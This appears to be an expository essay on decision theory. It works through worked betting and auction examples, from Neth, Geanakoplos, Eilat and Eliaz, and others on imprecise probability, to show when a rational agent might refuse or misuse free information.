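In Neth's own examples, Ann can bet on the second of two coin flips and may watch the first before she chooses. In the simpler example, the coin is fair, and a bet on either side wins 1 or loses 2. The first flip tells her nothing about the second, so if she reasons correctly, she will decline to bet whatever she sees. But she thinks she will commit the gambler's fallacy with probability ε, which would make her 90% confident of tails after heads, and of heads after tails. She would then take a bet with an expected payoff of −1/2. Watching the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2, so any doubt about her reasoning, however small,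 gives her a reason not to watch.

In the other example, the first flip is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and one head should raise Ann's probability for another to 2/3. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses 1, or a reckless one that wins 2 or loses 10. After a head, a modest bet on heads is worth 1/3 and a reckless one is worth −2, but if she overreacts to the first flip she will prefer the reckless bet. Watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse if she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7. (Neth sets her inflated belief at 0.9, where the two bets tie exactly, so it has to be slightly higher for the example to work.)

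### The case for self-doubt

Whether an agent will update correctly is a fact about the world, and Neth thinks a reasonable agent should not be certain of such facts. A person might have a stroke, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. Psychologists have also found that people often neglect base rates and commit the gambler's fallacy. Anyone who reads these findings, or remembers reasoning badly herself, has evidence that she might make the same mistakes.

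An agent that gives such mistakes a probability of zero can never use Bayes's rule to change its mind about them, even if it learns that it has just taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy. The bettor who counted copies had a similar problem, because his model gave copying a probability of zero. An agent can also think Bayes's rule is correct and still doubt its own reasoning, just as a runner can plan to finish a ten-kilometre race and still admit that she might not.

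Neth proves that if an agent has any amount of this doubt, there is some decision in which it should refuse the information. Suppose an agent's belief after a certain signal should be r, but the agent thinks it might instead arrive at a higher belief, q. It is offered a bet that is worth taking only above some probability between r and q, and that is cancelled if any other signal arrives. The agent would take this bet only by mistake, so it does better not to look at the signal. The dealer's problem with the lenient expert had the same structure, but Ann can anticipate hers.

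The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. Under that assumption, Neth also shows that self-doubt never makes information more valuable. But the value often stays positive. Even with a 5% chance of reading the forecast backwards, the bettor should pay up to 0.175 for it.

Neth suggests that self-doubt explains why people sometimes avoid information. A patient may decline a blood test because she might see a worrying trend in a small change within the normal range. A teacher may mark essays without names because he might give too much weight to a student's last grade. Investors may avoid checking their shares every day because they might react to small movements. Neth grants that there are other explanations, such as dread of bad news, and has no conclusive argument that self-doubt is the right one.

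### When the model itself is wrong

Ann judges her future mistakes by her present probabilities, so this kind of doubt can't reveal that those probabilities are wrong. The bettor who trusted the weather lost money because he applied Bayes's rule correctly to a wrong model. He could have been rightly certain beforehand that he would make no mistake in applying it.

He could doubt the model instead. Suppose he gives probability w to the weather making no difference. After the forecast, he puts the chance that the horse it favours will win at 0.75 − 0.25w. He bets if w is below 1/3 and stays out if it is higher. He sees no reason to refuse the forecast in either case, because his model now includes the doubt, and Good's theorem applies to this larger model.

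Doubt of this kind would protect him only if it were strong enough. If w is 0.2, he values the forecast at 0.10, bets on every race and still loses 1/2 each time on average.

### Looking without acting

Savage replied that a person is free to ignore an observation, but this freedom is not enough for Ann and the doubtful bettor. Once the bettor has mistaken the forecast for its opposite, he doesn't want to ignore it. He would have to make sure beforehand that he couldn't act on it, perhaps by leaving his money with a friend.

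Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who in Homer's story listens to the Sirens but has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't act on what he hears. The sailors plug their ears with wax so that they don't hear the song at all. The bettor would get a payoff of 0 whether he committed himself not to learn the weather forecast or not to use it, so he has no reason to prefer hearing it unless he enjoys forecasts.

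Ann can do better than either by committing to give up only the reckless bets. After a head, the modest bet on heads is her best option whether she overreacts or not, so watching the first flip is worth 1/3. If her chance of overreacting is 1/4, she expects −0.25 from watching with all the bets available, 0 from refusing to watch, and 0.33 from watching after giving up the reckless bets. Neth's theorems don't cover this solution, because they assume that the agent has the same options before and after it learns.

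The right commitment depends on where the agent expects to go wrong. The bettor could instruct a friend to bet on A in rain and on B in sunshine. If he would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion from a forecast of rain, this instruction gives him the full 0.25. But it doesn't help if he would mishear the forecast and tell the friend the wrong weather. Refusing information makes sense for an agent that can't usefully restrict its later choices. The teacher is probably in this position, since he can't order himself to give a student's name the weight it deserves.

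### Failing to notice that nothing happened

Ann expects that she might make a mistake. By contrast, *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) analyses agents that make systematic mistakes without knowing it. They take signals at face value and often draw no conclusion when a signal fails to arrive. The paper begins with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is that a dog did nothing in the night.

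One of the paper's examples can be retold as a rigged horse race. A bettor gives horse A a 2/7 chance of winning, B 3/7 and C 2/7. A bet on B wins or loses 1, so without information its expected value is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7, and he declines it. Two insiders know the result. One phones him whenever C will lose, and the other phones whenever A will lose.

| Horse that will win | Calls he gets | What he thinks possible | His probability for B | Payoff from his bet |
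|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Not C" | A or B | 3/5 | −1 |
| B | "Not C" and "not A" | B | 1 | 1 |
| C | "Not A" | B or C | 3/5 | −1 |

If only one insider phones, the other's silence reveals the winner. The bettor knows he has heard "not C", but he doesn't notice that he hasn't heard "not A". He therefore bets on B every time and loses 1/7 on average. A bettor who noticed the silence would bet only after two calls and gain 3/7 on average.

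One insider would have been better for him than two. If he hears only from the insider who phones about C, he bets after a call and declines otherwise, so his average payoff is 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. He averages 0 with no insider and −1/7 with two, so the second insider gives him supraoptimal knowledge.

Geanakoplos proves that an agent of this kind never does worse than it would with less information, correctly used, if it meets three conditions:

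- It never rules out the true state.
- If it thinks a state is possible, then in that state it would know everything it knows now.
- Any two sets of possibilities it might be left with either have no state in common, or one of them contains the other.

If the agent fails any of these conditions, there is some decision in which the finer information hurts it. The bettor with one insider meets all three, even though he never notices a silence. With two insiders, he fails the third, because "A or B" and "B or C" share B but neither contains the other.

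Geanakoplos interprets the last condition as orderly memory. If reports arrive in a fixed order, an agent meets the condition by remembering every report that came before the latest one it remembers. An agent that remembers good news and forgets bad news violates the condition, because it sometimes remembers only the earlier of two reports and sometimes only the later one.

In principle, the bettor could find his mistake without learning anything new about the race. His probability for B is now 3/7, and the calls will raise it to at least 3/5 no matter who is going to win. Under Bayes's rule, an agent's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might hold after a signal, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. So an agent that can foresee its belief rising in every case must be about to make a mistake.

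To run this check, he would have to work out in advance what he would conclude from each combination of calls, which Geanakoplos's agents don't do. The check also detects only mistakes in updating, so the bettor who trusted the weather would pass it. He expects to put A's chance at 3/4 half the time and at 1/4 the other half, which averages to his prior of 1/2.

### What a better model seems to be worth

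An agent that thinks its model may be wrong might pay for a better one, but it can't calculate the expected gain without knowing what the better model would be. Eilat and Eliaz therefore ask how much the agent could regret not buying one. For each model that fits what the agent already knows, the regret is the expected payoff from the best action minus the expected payoff from the action the agent currently plans, both calculated under that model. The largest of these regrets is the most the agent would pay. If better data cost more than that, Eilat and Eliaz call the agent "rationally misspecified".

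In one of their applications, a buyer bids for an object whose quality only the seller knows. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller accepts any bid at least as high as the quality. The object is worth b times its quality to the buyer, where b is between 1 and 2. If b = 1.6, a bid of p buys only objects of quality p or lower. Their quality averages p/2, so they are worth 0.8p to the buyer on average, and he loses an average of 0.2p per purchase. Since he buys with probability p, his average loss per bid is 0.2p², so he should bid nothing.

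The buyer has records of past qualities and past asking prices, but they don't show which price went with which quality. He treats price and quality as unrelated and expects the object to be worth 0.8 whatever he bids. He therefore chooses the bid p that maximises p(0.8 − p), which is 0.40, and loses 0.032 on average.

Now someone offers to sell him the asking prices split into two groups, for qualities below and above 0.5. He would most regret turning down the offer if every seller who asks between 0.20 and 0.40 had a low-quality object, worth 0.40 to him on average. Raising his bid from 0.20 to 0.40 would then gain him nothing from these sellers, and he would pay an extra 0.20 to the 20% of sellers who would have accepted 0.20. His regret would be 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so that is the most he would pay for the information.

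The table applies the same method to two other cut-offs and adds what the buyer would do with the data.

| Cut-off between the groups | The most he would pay | His new bid | His average loss | Actual value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | | 0.40 | 0.032 | |
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.50 | 0.050 | −0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 0.75 | 0.0875 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, the data make the buyer worse off. He learns that all sellers in the better group ask for more than 0.25, but he still assumes that price and quality are unrelated within the group. He therefore expects a higher bid to bring him objects of the group's average quality. He raises his bid to 0.50 and gets only the worst objects in the group. Eilat and Eliaz say in their introduction that finer data of this kind can only improve a player's decisions, but this buyer is a counterexample.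 He might pay more than twice as much for the harmful data as for the most useful data in the table.

He would never refuse these data if they were free, because the largest regret can't be negative. An agent that uses this measure may want a better model because it doubts its own, but it can't use that doubt to predict that an improvement will hurt.

The measure can also direct help to people who don't need it. In another application, a dietary supplement costs k and has no effect on health. Good health is worth 1, and half of people have it. People who are ill and don't take the supplement have an abnormal level of a chemical in their blood, and everyone wrongly believes the supplement improves health by correcting this level. If k is 1/3, half of people take the supplement in equilibrium.

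For all the non-takers know, everyone who takes the supplement is healthy and everyone else is ill. They would then be missing a gain of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so they would pay up to 2/3 to learn the truth. The takers can regret at most the 1/3 they spend on a useless supplement. If advisers have time for fewer than half of the population, the non-takers outbid the takers, learn that they were right not to take the supplement, and change nothing. The takers would each have gained 1/3 from the same advice.

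Sometimes more data appear to be worth nothing. Suppose a player has tried two options once each and judges them by their average payoffs. One always pays 2 and the other pays 3 or 1. If the risky option paid 3 the first time, a second trial could lower its average only to 2, a tie. If it paid 1, a second trial could raise its average only to 2. He expects no reason to switch in either case, so he won't pay for one more trial. Two more trials together could be worth up to 1/3 to him, because two payoffs of 1 after a 3 would lower the average to 5/3, and two payoffs of 3 after a 1 would raise it to 7/3.

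### Is a theory that permits refusal defective?

Ann's refusal of free information follows from ordinary expected-utility theory, though many theorists had regarded such refusals as a fault of rival theories. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever require or permit an agent to pay to avoid free data. In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that if the answer is no, the only acceptable theory they know of is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets certain technical conditions.

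Theories of imprecise probability represent an agent's belief by a set of probability functions. Under these theories, free information can make an agent worse off by its own standards. Wheeler gives an example, originally Seidenfeld's.

The agent puts the probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone will also toss a fair coin. A match occurs if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Because the coin is fair, the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever Germany's chances are. The agent must either take a bet that wins 1 on a match and loses 1 otherwise, or pay 0.50 to avoid the bet. It judges each option by the lowest expected payoff that any probability in its range for Germany would give.

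Before the toss, the bet is worth exactly 0, so the agent takes it. After heads, a match requires Germany to win, and after tails it requires Germany not to win. Either way, the agent's probability of a match now lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Theorists call this widening "dilation". The lowest expected payoff from the bet is now 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80, so the agent pays 0.50 to get out. The agent can foresee this before the toss, so it prefers not to see how the coin lands.

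That preference is correct under every probability in the agent's set. The bet averages 0 whatever Germany's chances are, while an agent that sees the coin always pays 0.50. As with Ann, the problem arises because the agent can't hold itself to its earlier choice. If it could commit to the bet before the toss, it would lose nothing by watching. Wheeler concludes that Good's principle applies much less widely than many decision theorists believe.

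In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) look for a way to keep imprecise probabilities without this result. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each, and half of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing which urn was picked, the agent values the bet at 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If it learns which urn was picked, the bet's expected payoff could be anything from −1 to 3. An agent that goes by the worst case then declines the bet and gets 0, so it would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

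Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. After the agent learns which urn the coin picked, this rule allows it to take or decline the bet. Because the agent might decline, the rule permits it to pay to avoid learning, but Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires this. They argue that a theory that only permits such payments is better than one that requires them, and that no rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

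If Neth is right, even this standard is too strict, because expected-utility theory requires Ann to refuse. Neth concludes that defenders of the theory should be careful about citing such refusals as objections to rival theories.

Still, Ann refuses because she thinks she might break the rules of her own theory, whereas Wheeler's agent refuses even though it is certain to follow its theory's rules at every step. A critic can therefore accept everything Neth says about Ann and still object to a theory under which an agent that fully trusts its own reasoning would pay to avoid free information.
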